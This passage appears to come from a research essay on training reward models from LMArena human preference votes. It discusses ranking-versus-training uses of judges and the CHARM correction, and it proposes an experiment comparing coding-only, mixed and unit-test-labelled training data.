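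Ranking models and training them use a judge's decisions differently. A ranking averages out the judge's errors, as it does voters' errors, while training relies on individual comparisons between answers from the same model. A judge that has learned to recognise a strong model's style may be bad at picking the best of 16 answers from a weak model.

This is also a reason for caution about *CHARM* (2025), which proposes correcting reward models with Arena scores. It assumes that an ideal reward model's scores should correlate strongly with the leaderboard, and finds that some reward models score certain AI models' answers higher than those models' Arena rankings justify. Removing this favouritism seems sensible, but the correction relies on one number per model, which contains no information about which of that model's answers were good. Calibrating against a coding or math leaderboard would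 have the same limitation.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full round of voting. This is again a choice between versions, so a good ranking is what matters. But a developer with hundreds of candidates may select the one that the reward model overrates most. The human votes that follow would reveal this if the reward model had predicted voters' preferences incorrectly, but not if it had accurately reproduced a weakness in their judgment.

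### The experiment that is missing

A direct test could plausibly favor either approach. Votes from a single task contain fewer conflicting preferences. In the French data, for example, code blocks helped answers to coding prompts and hurt answers to writing prompts, and training a reward model only on coding votes would avoid that conflict. But a reward model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer, so with enough mixed votes it can learn to favor code blocks for coding prompts and not for writing prompts. The mixed data also includes all the coding votes, plus many others from which the model may learn something general, such as what a clear explanation looks like. Narrowing might therefore help when data is scarce and make little difference when it is plentiful.

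Coding would be the easiest subject to start with. LMArena's 2025 release has 135,634 votes, and if about 26% are on coding prompts, as in its analysis from the same period, that makes some 35,000, well above the number that Chi and colleagues used. A researcher could train four reward models from the same base:

| Training data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 20,000 coding votes | The value of votes from one task |
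| 20,000 votes drawn from all prompts | The value of mixed votes, at the same size |
| All 135,634 votes | Whether discarding the other votes was worth it |
| 20,000 pairs of programs labelled by unit tests | How votes compare with automatic checks |

The researcher would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, on the same coding prompts and with the same method. The next step would be to test the trained models on new programming problems with thorough hidden tests, record the length of their answers, and enter the models in an arena to collect blind votes. If the models solved about 70% of 2,000 problems, a difference of three percentage points between two of them would be just large enough to detect. The researcher would need to repeat the training several times with each reward model to make sure the difference wasn't a fluke of one run.

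If coding votes reflect correctness better than mixed votes do, a model trained on them should pass more hidden tests than one trained on an equal number of mixed votes. If they mainly reflect the tastes of people who ask for code, the model trained on them would win more votes on coding prompts but pass no more tests. Vote counts alone would show the same improvement in both cases.
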